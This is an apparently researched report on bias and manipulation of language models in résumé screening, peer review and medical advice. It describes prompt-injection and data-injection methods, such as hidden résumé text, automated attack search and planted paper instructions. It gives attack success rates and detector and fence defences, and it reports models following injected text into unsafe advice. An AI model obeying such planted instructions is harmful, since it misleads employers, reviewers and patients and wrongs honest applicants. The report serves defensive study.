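The gap is very large for products, smaller for other items, and absent for films described by GPT-3.5. The human figures are rough because only 13 people took part, six for each type of item. People also preferred GPT-4's abstracts to the human-written ones, so the models' preference for them may partly reflect quality.

If models' preference for model-written text carries over to job applications, an applicant who writes their own cover letter could lose to an equally qualified one who used a chatbot. Laurito and colleagues call this a "gate tax", because people would have to pay for a good model to avoid discrimination. It would do more harm to groups that use such tools less. The researchers also suggest that some of the preference may be ordinary social bias, since human writing can contain signs of class, race or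 nationality that a model's prose lacks.

The experiment did not include résumés or cover letters, and its models are now old. It also compared descriptions of identical items, whereas real applicants differ in qualifications. Using AI has its own risk for women. The PNAS study of November 2026 found that models' wording for women could lower their scores.

### How the question is put

The wording of a question can change a model's advice even when the facts stay the same. In the first study of *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025), GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 answered the same 22 questions as 285 people from a representative US sample. Thirteen questions were moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work, and nine set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save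 water in a drought.

In the moral dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did, even when acting would help more people. Psychologists call this omission bias. However, the models were more altruistic than people in the questions about the common good, so they did not exaggerate every human failing.

A second study, with 474 new participants, reworded the dilemmas so that "yes" and "no" swapped meanings. Most models leaned towards "no" under either wording, while people did not. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model may answer "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and help and when asked whether to stay on the call. Both biases reappeared in a third study, which used everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

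If the same tendency affected hiring, a model could answer "no" to both "Should we invite this applicant?" and "Should we reject this applicant?", and the outcome would depend on which question the employer asked. Cheung and colleagues did not test hiring, but an employer can check for the tendency by asking the model both questions about a sample of applications.

The researchers attribute these biases to post-training. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that they compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained as a chatbot showed both biases, but the version with only pretraining did not, and neither did Centaur, which was trained further on data from psychology experiments. One of the researchers, Maximilian Maier, suggests that people's ratings of answers, which developers use in post-training, are not enough to detect such inconsistencies.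 A rater who sees one cautious answer at a time can't notice that the model would also have answered "no" to the opposite question.

This comparison covers a single model family, and the pretrained version is not necessarily a better adviser. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) make the general point in their title, *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*. Not all chatbots favour inaction. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, researchers asked 1,000 times whether to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley, killing one person to save several. OpenAI's o1-mini answered "yes" 99.2% of the time, compared with 41.5% for GPT-4o.

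Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' moral judgements. They concluded that earlier findings about those judgements could not stand.

When a model compares job applicants, its choice between two of them can depend on who else is on the list. Suppose one candidate has more experience and another has better qualifications. Adding a third who is slightly worse than the first in every respect should not change the choice between the first two, but it often makes people favour the first. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova and Yordanov, 2024) found this attraction effect in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and irrelevant details about the third candidate, such as gender, made it stronger. An employer can avoid the effect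 by having the model score each applicant in a separate prompt.

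## How a crafted input changes a model's verdict

If an accidental change of wording can alter a model's verdict, an applicant can deliberately look for wording that does so. The best-known method is prompt injection, in which someone places text in material the model reads to make it follow the writer's aims instead of those of the person or company that deployed it. Other methods use false facts or small changes of phrasing instead of instructions.

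### One stream of text

When a model screens résumés for a payroll job, it receives the employer's instructions, the job description and the résumé as a single sequence of tokens. Its calculation of the next token doesn't mark the employer's tokens as having authority over the applicant's. If the résumé contains an instruction to the screening tool, the model has to infer from context whether to follow it or treat it as information about the applicant.

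Developers add markers that show where the operator's text ends and other material begins. But the markers are tokens like the rest of the input, and how reliably a model follows them depends on its training. Ordinary software can enforce a stricter boundary. For example, a database program can receive a command and a customer's name through separate inputs, so nothing typed as a name can run as a command.

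Barach (2026), in *ResumeShield*, states the condition for a successful injection formally. Let I be the part of the prompt that the model treats as instructions. An attack needs some piece of text t for which:

t ⊆ applicant's text and t ⊆ I

The simplest screening tools paste the résumé directly after the employer's instructions, so the whole résumé falls within I. The formula assumes that I has a sharp boundary, like the one in a database, but in a real language model, text outside I can still sometimes act as an instruction.

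Résumés are well suited to such attacks because the applicant supplies the document. The attacker's main difficulty is that a recruiter may open the file, so applicants who try this tend to hide the text, for example by matching its colour to the background. The software still extracts it, so the model receives text that the recruiter doesn't see. Barach cites a study that found hidden injections in about 1% of roughly 200,000 real résumés.

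Injection through a résumé is indirect because the operator's software passes the injected text to the model as part of the document. In a direct attack, the person typing to the model tries to override the operator's instructions, as an applicant might in an automated chat interview. Developers report separate success rates for the two kinds of attack.

### Four kinds of crafted input

Instruction injection gives the model an order, such as to rate the applicant highly. The writer needs to know only that a language model will read the file and that the text will survive conversion to plain text. If the model follows the order, any part of its output can change. A weak applicant's score can jump to the top of the scale, and the model may give the recruiter coherent reasons for that score.

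Data injection adds concealed or false content that supplies apparent facts rather than orders, such as a certificate the applicant doesn't hold. The writer has to know what the employer wants, which the job advertisement usually states. The model follows its instructions correctly but assesses the applicant on false evidence. According to the résumé study that Barach cites, invented qualifications can work more reliably than orders, because many tools first extract fields such as years of experience and then score only those fields. Extraction may drop an order, but a false "nine years" goes into the score and would mislead a logistic regression as easily as a language model.

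Small rewordings exploit the fact that a model's output depends on the exact words, without giving the model instructions or lying to it. They matter most near a cut-off. Suppose the employer invites everyone with a score of at least 0.60. An applicant at 0.58 needs phrasing that raises the odds of "yes" by only 9%, while an applicant at 0.20 needs phrasing that multiplies them by six. Nobody can tell by reading which synonym will help, so the writer has to see some verdicts to find phrasing that works. Applicants rarely see an employer's scores, but they can try drafts on a public chatbot and hope that the employer's tool responds similarly.

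Instead of guessing which wording will work, an attacker can use a program that generates many versions of a text, submits them to a model and keeps the changes that move the output towards a chosen goal. That goal can be a higher score, a particular verdict or an action by an agent. If the attacker has a copy of an open model, the program can use the model's weights to work out which tokens to change. Against a closed model, it needs many queries or a similar open model to develop the attack on. Another language model can also write and refine the attacks.

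### Where self-promotion becomes manipulation

A résumé screener does the same job as an LLM-as-a-judge, a model that developers use to grade other models' answers. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) surveys research on these judges and reports the same position bias that audits of hiring found.

A common remedy for position bias is to run each comparison in both orders and declare a tie if the two results disagree. This removes the advantage a candidate gets from the order but can leave the employer with few decisions. In GPT-4o-mini, the bias was so strong that at least 85% of its choices between a woman and a man would end in a tie.

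Length can also raise a score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes this problem in HealthBench, which scores models' health advice against lists of criteria. A longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion, so a developer could raise a model's score by making its answers longer without making them more useful. On the clinicians' version of the test, OpenAI corrects for this by subtracting 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. The correction lowers GPT-5.5's score from 57.2 to 51.8, as its answers averaged 3,818 characters.

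An employer that has a model score cover letters against a list of desired qualities creates the same incentive. A long letter that mentions every quality may beat a short one from a better applicant. A confident tone and references to prestigious institutions may also help, because a model given only the file can't check whether the confidence is deserved. Barach cites controlled experiments in which adding self-promotional text reliably improved a candidate's ranking when the candidates were about equally good and few of them used such text. Sometimes the added text moved a weaker candidate above a stronger one.

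There is therefore no sharp line between presenting oneself well and manipulating the tool. An applicant who ran payroll for 300 people can say so plainly, describe the work as "industry-leading payroll transformation", change the number to 3,000, or hide a paragraph of praise that only software will read. Recruiters have always had to deal with exaggeration and lies. Hidden text is easier to condemn because the applicant wrote it for a machine and deliberately hid it from people.

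### Training models to rank instructions

One defence is to train the model to give instructions different weight according to their source. In an instruction hierarchy, the developer's rules outrank the operator's, the operator's outrank the user's, and text from documents or web pages has no authority. A related method, structured queries, is to mark the boundary between instructions and data with reserved tokens and train the model to follow only what comes before the boundary. Both methods require changing the model itself, so an employer that rents a model from OpenAI or Anthropic has to rely on the developer's training.

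OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an attacker model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* explains that GPT-Red learned through self-play, with rewards for the attacks it found. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. GPT-6 Astra, the next generation, released in September 2026, failed on 0.01% of direct attacks and 0.21% of indirect ones, and the indirect rate was about one-eighteenth of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

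Some of the improvement may be specific to the test, because the attacks came from GPT-Red, the same system that OpenAI used to attack the model during training. The difference between direct and indirect attacks is likely to be more general, because the model has to let a résumé or web page influence its verdict, but it can often completely ignore a user's attempt to override the operator's rules.

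### Detectors and false alarms

A detector searches the file for signs of an attack before the model reads it. Barach's has three parts. They look for text that doesn't show on the page, for invisible or disguised characters, and for sentences that address the evaluator instead of describing the applicant. Each finding has a weight between 0 and 1. The risk score r starts at the largest weight, and each further finding of weight w changes it as follows:

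new r = r + w · (1 − r) / 2

Findings of 0.6 and 0.4 combine to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 / 2 = 0.68, just under the 0.70 at which the detector labels a file malicious. Dividing by 2 keeps many weak findings from adding up to a malicious label on an applicant's file. Barach set the weights by hand and recommends that employers adjust them.

The test used 104 invented résumés, 72 of which contained an injection. Half of the injections used well-known phrasings, and half used paraphrases that Barach wrote to get past the detector. The detector caught all 36 well-known phrasings and 32 of the 36 paraphrases. The four it missed were in visible text. Barach calls the attacker's problem a "concealment dilemma": an attacker can rephrase to avoid the search for suspicious wording, but hiding the text is itself a signal, and a recruiter may read the text if it is left visible. The dilemma is weaker if nobody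 opens the file.

The detector raised no false alarms on the 32 clean résumés. With a sample that small, the true rate could still be as high as about 9%, and real résumés vary far more than invented ones. If 400 people apply for the payroll job and 1% of them hide an injection, a detector this good with a false alarm rate of just 1% would flag about four cheats and about four honest applicants. Barach warns that false alarms may affect some applicants more than others, because unusual formatting depends on the tools and templates people have, and advises sending flagged files to a person instead of rejecting them.

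Using a language model as the detector creates a further problem, because the detector must also read the suspicious text, which may contain instructions for it.

### Separating the résumé from the instructions

An employer can also change how its software builds the prompt. ResumeShield puts the résumé between two markers, which Barach calls a fence, and adds a line to the employer's instructions telling the model never to follow instructions inside the fence. The software first deletes any copies of the markers from the résumé so an applicant can't close the fence early. These changes add about 55 tokens per application.

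Barach compared each résumé containing an injection with the same résumé without it. An attack counted as successful if the screener followed the injected instruction, the score rose by more than 10 points out of 100, or the verdict changed to the most favourable class.

| Defence | Successful attacks out of 72 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 100% |
| Deleting sentences that resemble known instructions | 44 | 61.1% |
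| Removing text that doesn't show on the page | 24 | 33.3% |
| All filters, including one for disguised characters | 12 | 16.7% |
| Fence alone | 0 | 0% |
| Fence and all filters | 0 | 0% |

The test used no language model, so the zeros are not evidence about language models. The screener was a simple program that followed every instruction it recognised outside the fence and ignored everything inside it, which guaranteed that the fence would succeed and the undefended tool would fail. Barach acknowledges that a fence would only partly work on a commercial model, but maintains that the defences should still rank in the same order, with separation ahead of filtering.

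That ranking also depends on the simulation. Suppose a real model followed every instruction outside the fence and 20% of those inside it. The fence alone would let through 20% of attacks, more than the 16.7% that got past the filters. Using both would let through about 3%, if the two failed independently. A fence is easy enough to add that it is worth using in any case, but an employer needs to test it on its own model before relying on it.

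The filter results are more informative because they depend on which text each filter removes. Ignoring all text that isn't visible on the page stopped 48 of the 72 attacks, without having to recognise any particular wording. An employer can get this protection by extracting only the text that a person would see.

Neither filters nor fences solve data injection. Filters remove a false qualification that the applicant has hidden, but a visible one passes through as ordinary content. Fences make no difference, because the model is supposed to use the fenced text to judge the applicant.

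### Limiting what the output can trigger

Some designs limit the damage a successful attack can do. An attacker can do much more through an agent that can read email, send messages and spend money than through a tool that can only return a number. A common restriction is to require a person's approval before the system takes a consequential action.

OpenAI tested a policy that told the model when to stop and ask the user, using simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. The policy reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, and its overall rate of harmful or unauthorised outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%. GPT-6 Astra's overall rate fell less, from 3.4% to 3.0%. These tests measured mistakes in general, not just those caused by injection. The policy was part of the model's instructions, so it worked only when the model followed it,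 whereas a payment system that requires a signature doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

Such limits help less with hiring decisions, because the applicant wants to change the score itself, and a tool that can return only a number from 0 to 100 can still return the wrong one. But the limits can stop one applicant from affecting others. If the model compares 20 résumés in one prompt, text in one of them could lower the scores of the other 19. Scoring each résumé in a separate prompt prevents this and also avoids the attraction effect.

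### Attack rates on recent models

The attack success rates that developers publish depend heavily on the test. The table gives the share of indirect attacks that succeeded or, where the attacker had several attempts, the chance that at least one succeeded.

| Model | Test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's internal test, per attack | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's internal test, per attack | 0.21% |
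| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect test | 2.87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's test, within 15 attempts | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's test, within 15 attempts | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding task, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent operating a screen, one attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent operating a screen, 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |

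The figure for GPT-6 Sol comes from *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). If OpenAI tested both models the same way, GPT-6 Sol failed almost 14 times as often as Astra. An employer can't assume that one model in a family is as well protected as another. Price and size aren't reliable guides either, since GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna resisted slightly more attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol.

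Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, has a benchmark of 1,810 attacks chosen from public competitions held in 2026. The attackers tried to make agents steal or destroy data, compromise systems or transfer money. If every attempt had the same chance of success, Astra's 8.5% would correspond to about 0.6% per attempt, roughly three times the rate in OpenAI's internal test. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result up to then on a Gray Swan injection benchmark.

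Claude Opus 4.6's vulnerability to attack depended heavily on the setting. It resisted every attack in a restricted coding task but did badly when it operated a computer through its screen, according to results VentureBeat took from Anthropic's system card of February 2026. Without safeguards, 78.6% of attacks on the screen-operating agent had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If every attempt had the same 17.8% chance of success, the figure would have reached 98% after 20 attempts. Some targets were evidently much harder than others, and some withstood all 200 attempts.

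All these attacks were fixed in advance or came from a known attacker. Success rates usually rise when attackers study a particular defence and adapt to it. For example, OpenAI found that GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.1 succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers.

Suppose 100 of the 10,000 applications an employer receives each year contain an injection. At Astra's 0.21% rate, the employer should expect about one successful attack every five years, compared with about three a year at 2.87%. These rates may understate the risk to a screening tool, because the tests mostly involve instructions to do something plainly harmful, which developers train models to refuse. Raising a job applicant's score from 60 to 75 looks much more like the model's normal work. The rates are also for particular versions and may not hold for successors such as GPT-6.2.

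### Whether a complete fix is possible

Security organisations still treat prompt injection as an open problem. OWASP, a foundation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, ranks it first in its 2025 list for applications built on language models. Government institutes are also helping to measure it. Staff from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute co-wrote an analysis of a large public competition in indirect injection with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

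With better training, models already rarely obey planted instructions in some tests, and they could do so even less often. It is harder to guarantee that a model will never obey one, because the model learns from examples to distinguish instructions from data, and no test can cover every text an attacker might write. An institution that needs certainty has to use the surrounding software to limit what the model can read and do.

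A model that never follows instructions in a résumé is still vulnerable to data injection, because its verdict has to depend on what the résumé says. If the model has only the file to go on, a convincing lie will work. The employer therefore has to check the facts elsewhere, for instance by asking the body that issues the payroll certificate whether the applicant holds one.

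## Manipulation measured in hiring, peer review and medicine

Most applicants who hide text in their résumés use it to list qualifications, and few use it to give the model orders. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, the résumé study that Barach cites, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 real résumés for hidden text and flagged 2,030, about 1%. In over 90% of these, the hidden text was only professional content, most often lists of skills. The rest contained orders such as "Hire Me". The researchers did not check whether the applicants had the skills they listed, so some of the hidden text may be true.

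### Hidden text in real résumés

The résumés came from hireEZ, which runs a recruitment platform. In its applicant-matching product, 1.19% of résumés from July 2024 to November 2025 were flagged. In a larger collection from employers' applicant-tracking systems, dating back to 2019, 0.91% were flagged.

The paper's abstract reports a noticeable increase over the past one to two years, but the latest figures show a fall. In the applicant-tracking data, the rate stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and dropped to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. The rate in the matching product also fell, from about 1.5% to 1.0%, but the number of manipulated résumés there still grew because total applications grew faster than the rate fell. The researchers suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and fear of detection caused the fall, but they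 tested neither explanation.

Applicants were already hiding lists of skills in 2019, before language models were common in screening, presumably to fool software that searched for keywords. Much of what the study counts as prompt injection would therefore work on older tools too, so it is weak evidence against language models in particular.

To validate the count, the researchers ran two detectors on 62,029 résumés from the matching product and checked samples by hand:

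| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked | Manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the cheaper detector | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Only the slower detector | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues used the cheaper detector for the full count. The hand checks imply that about 86% of its flags were correct, though nobody checked its flags in the older applicant-tracking data. The researchers call their 1% a conservative lower bound, but removing the false alarms would lower it to about 0.9%. The true rate could also be much higher. Checks of 100 unflagged résumés found no manipulation, but that result is compatible with a rate of up to about 3% among all unflagged résumés, or some 1,800 missed cases.

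hireEZ supplied the data, employs one of the paper's authors and uses both detectors in its products, so it has a commercial interest in the problem and in the detectors' performance. The researchers released their code, but privacy rules and contracts prevent them from releasing the résumés, so outsiders can't repeat the count.

The study also doesn't show whether hidden text helped anyone. The data did not include employers' decisions, and the researchers chose not to test the attacks on working screening systems.

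### What a detector costs honest applicants

Suppose 10,000 people apply for jobs and 100 of them manipulate their résumés. A detector that catches 90% of the manipulated résumés and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones will flag 90 manipulated résumés and 99 honest ones. An employer that automatically rejects everyone flagged will therefore reject more honest applicants than manipulators.

Zhang and colleagues tested three general-purpose detectors on a set with the same proportions, 100 manipulated résumés and 9,900 honest ones. PromptGuard caught 5 manipulated résumés and wrongly flagged about 6 honest ones. PromptArmor caught 7 and wrongly flagged about 5. DataSentinel caught 87 but wrongly flagged over 9,000. These tools look for suspicious wording, but a hidden list of skills is worded like an ordinary one.

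hireEZ's cheaper detector did much better because it looks for text that a reader can't see. Its hand-checked results imply a false alarm rate of about 0.18%, or 18 of the 9,900 honest applicants. Typical false alarms came from decorative text, unusual headers and fragments of watermarks left by file-conversion software. An applicant could trigger one without knowing that the file contained anything unusual.

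### When several applicants manipulate the ranking

Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured what an applicant can gain by adding one sentence to a résumé. Their paper, *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, reports the self-promotion experiments that Barach cites. They had two models rank ten invented applicants for an IT support job before and after adding the sentence, which either praised the applicant as exceptionally well qualified or ordered the model to rate the applicant above all others. In one set of tests, all ten applicants had five years of experience. In another, half had ten years and half had five.

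The table shows how many places the applicant rose on average when nobody else added such a sentence.

| Model and added sentence | All equally experienced | More experienced applicant | Less experienced applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, praise | 4.2 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, order | 4.1 | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, praise | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, order | 2.4 | 1.0 | 2.6 |

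Among ten equal applicants, the average starting rank is 5.5, so an applicant can rise by at most 4.5 places on average. DeepSeek-V3.2 raised applicants by nearly that much in response to a single sentence of praise. GPT-4o-mini mostly ignored praise but often followed the instruction. Neither is a current frontier model, and the experiment covered only one job.

Baxi and colleagues' conclusion that less experienced applicants can "occasionally" outrank more experienced ones understates the result for DeepSeek-V3.2 and the order. If a model ranks everyone by experience, the less experienced half start in eighth place on average, and a gain of 6.5 places moves them to about 1.5, ahead of nearly all the more experienced applicants.

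A weaker manipulation changes the outcome mainly in close cases, because it can reverse only small differences in merit. The cut-off also determines who loses out. If a recruiter interviews the top 30 of 400 applicants and a manipulator jumps from 50th place to first, the applicant who was 30th loses the interview, while the one who was first drops to second and is still interviewed.

The gains shrank as more applicants added the sentence. With DeepSeek-V3.2, hardly any of them rose once about eight in ten did it. Simple arithmetic explains most of this. Suppose a model always puts manipulators above honest applicants and the ten are otherwise equal:

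| Manipulators out of ten | Average change for each manipulator | Average change for each honest applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | up 4.5 places | down 0.5 |
| 3 | up 3.5 | down 1.5 |
| 5 | up 2.5 | down 2.5 |
| 8 | up 1 | down 4 |

The researchers measured gains against a ranking in which nobody manipulates, but an applicant deciding whether to manipulate has to consider what others are doing. If eight others are manipulating, an honest applicant would place 9.5th on average, and joining them would improve that to 5th. In this simplified case, the gain from joining is 4.5 places however many others manipulate. Widespread manipulation therefore wouldn't necessarily discourage applicants from manipulating, and could force honest ones to copy it to keep their place.

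Real hiring is far from that point. At hireEZ's rate of 1%, about four of 400 applications would contain hidden text. If all four applicants rose from below the cut-off into the top 30, they would take four interviews from honest applicants.

### Attack rates and the price of defence

*AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (Mu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of models and attacks, using real job advertisements and LinkedIn profiles. The models classed each candidate as no match, a potential match or a strong match. An attack succeeded if it moved the candidate up at least one class. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against some of the models when no defence was used.

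| Model | Order to the model | Hidden keywords | Invented experience | False claim that the job's requirements had changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 83% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 92% | 94% | 97% | 96% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning | 21% | 9% | 17% | 38% |
| GPT-4o mini | 13% | 7% | 40% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 8% | 19% | 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39% | 14% | 29% | 33% |

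Mu and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's safety training method made the GPT-5 models vulnerable. The amount of reasoning seems to matter more, since GPT-5 mini resisted most attacks when it reasoned at length. An employer that turns reasoning off to save money may therefore lose much of its protection. Some of the upgrades may also be due to chance, because the models ran at their default temperatures and could have classed the same file differently on a second run.

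False job requirements were usually the most effective attack. A model can reject an order to favour a candidate and still act on a false note that the employer now accepts beginners. These rates are far above the 0.21% that OpenAI reported for indirect attacks on GPT-6 Astra, though the models are older and the attacks are different.

The researchers tried to defend the model by warning it in the prompt to reject candidates who cheat, and by training it further to recognise injected instructions. Both defences made it stricter with honest candidates.

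| Defence | Average attack success | Honest candidates classed as a match |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | 46.2% |
| Warning | 32.1% | 33.7% |
| Training | 26.8% | 35.9% |
| Both | 16.0% | 26.8% |

If 100 of 10,000 applicants manipulated their résumés, using both defences would prevent about 26 upgrades, but about 1,900 honest applicants would no longer be rated a match. An employer could recover some of those honest applicants by lowering its standard for a match, but it would have to measure the loss first. Some of the 1,900 may have been poor matches anyway.

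Mu and colleagues tested whether attacks could promote clearly unsuitable people, using 19 candidate-job pairings that three human judges had all rejected. The models classed 5.3% of these as a potential or strong match without an attack, and upgraded 42.2% with one. The sample is small, but it suggests that the attacks affected more than borderline cases.

The choice of model can affect an honest applicant even more. Without any attack, a small DeepSeek model classed 80% of candidates as matches, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did so for 20% of the same candidates.

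### Hidden instructions in papers under review

Researchers have also hidden instructions in their own papers to influence AI-assisted peer review. Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (July 2025) reported such instructions in 17 papers whose lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 such papers. Most demanded a positive review, but three listed strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. Lin searched public preprints for known phrases, so the count misses papers whose authors worded the instructions differently or removed them before publishing.

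One co-author told Nikkei Asia that the text was a trap for "lazy reviewers" who break the rules by using AI. Lin replies that a trap doesn't need to benefit the author. An instruction to review a different paper would expose the reviewer just as well.

Such instructions can work. Lin cites an experiment in which manipulation raised average review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. Authors can also raise their scores by rewriting their papers, which a ban on hidden text doesn't cover. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes an experiment in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI review scores by 0.45 points on average.

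The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) found a handful of hidden instructions in papers it had accepted for 2025. ICML's *Publication Ethics* calls the practice scientific misconduct and compares it to bribing a reviewer who isn't allowed to take bribes. ICML did not reject the papers, because the conference was about a week away, but it reported the authors to its board. The Blog of the APA's *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025) quotes an author who added a hidden prompt without consulting the co-authors and whose paper was rejected for it by another major conference. ICML's rules for 2026, *Peer-review Ethics*, allow it to reject all of an author's submissions for prompt injection, even if some co-authors knew nothing about it.

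ICML then used hidden instructions itself to catch reviewers who used language models after agreeing not to. It told any model reading a paper to include two unusual phrases in the review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that this exposed 795 reviews by 506 people, about 1% of all reviews. ICML rejected 497 papers submitted by offending reviewers. Those rejections were for reviewers' use of AI, so they don't measure how many authors manipulated their papers.

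The operation is still some of the best field evidence that injection works. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most frontier models obeyed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. The instruction was only to include two phrases, which is harmless, so a model had little reason to refuse. In the 795 reviews, planted text also passed through a model into real assessments that people submitted and were responsible for.

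NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, adopted a similar method in 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the reviewer Sören Auer rejected a paper after noticing the hidden text, which he mistakenly thought its authors had planted. He withdrew the rejection after finding the same kind of text in a second paper. He suspects that other reviewers may have made the same mistake without discovering it.

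### Manipulated medical advice

In hiring and peer review, the person who plants the text usually hopes to benefit from the decision, but in medicine an outsider could plant text that harms the patient. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) reports on 216 simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models. In half of them, a program secretly added text to the patient's message. Some additions promoted a product in terms that fitted the patient's situation, and others cited invented studies or guidelines.

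The models gave unsafe advice in 102 of the 108 manipulated conversations and in 4 of the 108 without manipulation. The unsafe advice persisted two turns later in 75 of the manipulated conversations. The 108 conversations covered only 12 medical scenarios, with three attempts per model, so they are not 108 independent tests.

The most dangerous scenario tested whether models would recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy. Claude 3 Haiku refused in all three attempts, while GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite recommended it every time. In October 2025, the researchers tried a refined attack on larger models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended thalidomide in five of five attempts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in four of five. None did so without the attack. With only five attempts, even five successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as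 about 55%.

This attacker has more power than a job applicant, because changing a patient's message requires access to the patient's software, for example through a malicious browser extension. An attacker with that access might be able to alter the displayed answer directly. Because the added text arrives as part of the user's own request, training a model to ignore instructions in documents may give little protection.

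The patient sees their own question and an answer that may cite convincing evidence, but not the text that manipulated the model. A doctor or pharmacist would probably stop a prescription for thalidomide in pregnancy, but red ginseng needs no prescription. The small models recommended it in all 45 conversations manipulated to promote it, including those with patients who had cancer or intestinal bleeding.

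## Whether the human reviewer corrects the model

Institutions hope that every reviewer will catch bad recommendations before they cause harm, as a pharmacist does by refusing to dispense thalidomide to a pregnant patient. The reviewer must notice the error, have better judgment than the model in that case, and be free to overrule it. In the payroll example, a recruiter who reads only the top 30 of 400 files won't notice that the model underrated the applicant in 50th place. One who does read that file may be no better than the model at judging who would do the job well, or may hesitate to overrule a ranking that the employer paid for.

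Reviewers can also overrule a model that is right. Suppose a model gives the right verdict on 85 of 100 applicants. If the recruiter reverses 60% of the 15 wrong verdicts and 10% of the 85 right ones, the review removes 9 errors and adds 8.5. Review reduces the number of errors only if:

(share of wrong verdicts reversed) / (share of right verdicts reversed) > right verdicts / wrong verdicts

For this model, the recruiter must be at least 5.7 times as likely to reverse a wrong verdict as a right one. For a model that is right 95% of the time, the figure is 19.

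### Automation bias among experts

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two kinds of error it can cause among clinicians. In an error of commission, the clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an error of omission, the clinician fails to act because the system did not prompt them to. A recruiter who never opens a low-ranked file may make an error of omission.

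Expertise reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. The clearest estimate in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which established the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The suggestions were simulated, so the experiment measured how people respond to supposed AI advice, not how a real product performs.

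### Résumé screening with a biased adviser

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people correct racial bias in hiring advice. In the study, 528 people in the United States screened résumés for 16 occupations, eight high-status (such as construction manager) and eight low-status (such as housekeeper). In each task, they saw two White men, two men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic) and a fifth candidate whose résumé was for a different job. Names and memberships, such as a post in an Asian student union, indicated race. Earlier raters had judged the four suitable résumés to be of similar quality.

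Participants had four minutes to choose three candidates for interview. Anyone who avoided the unsuitable candidate had to choose two from one group and one from the other, and the researchers recorded how often the majority was White. Participants did the first task without AI, then three more in random order with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations. Neutral recommendations included one candidate from each group, and severely biased recommendations included both candidates from one group. For moderate bias, the researchers used the rates at which three real language models had favoured White candidates when matching résumés to jobs, or reversed those rates.

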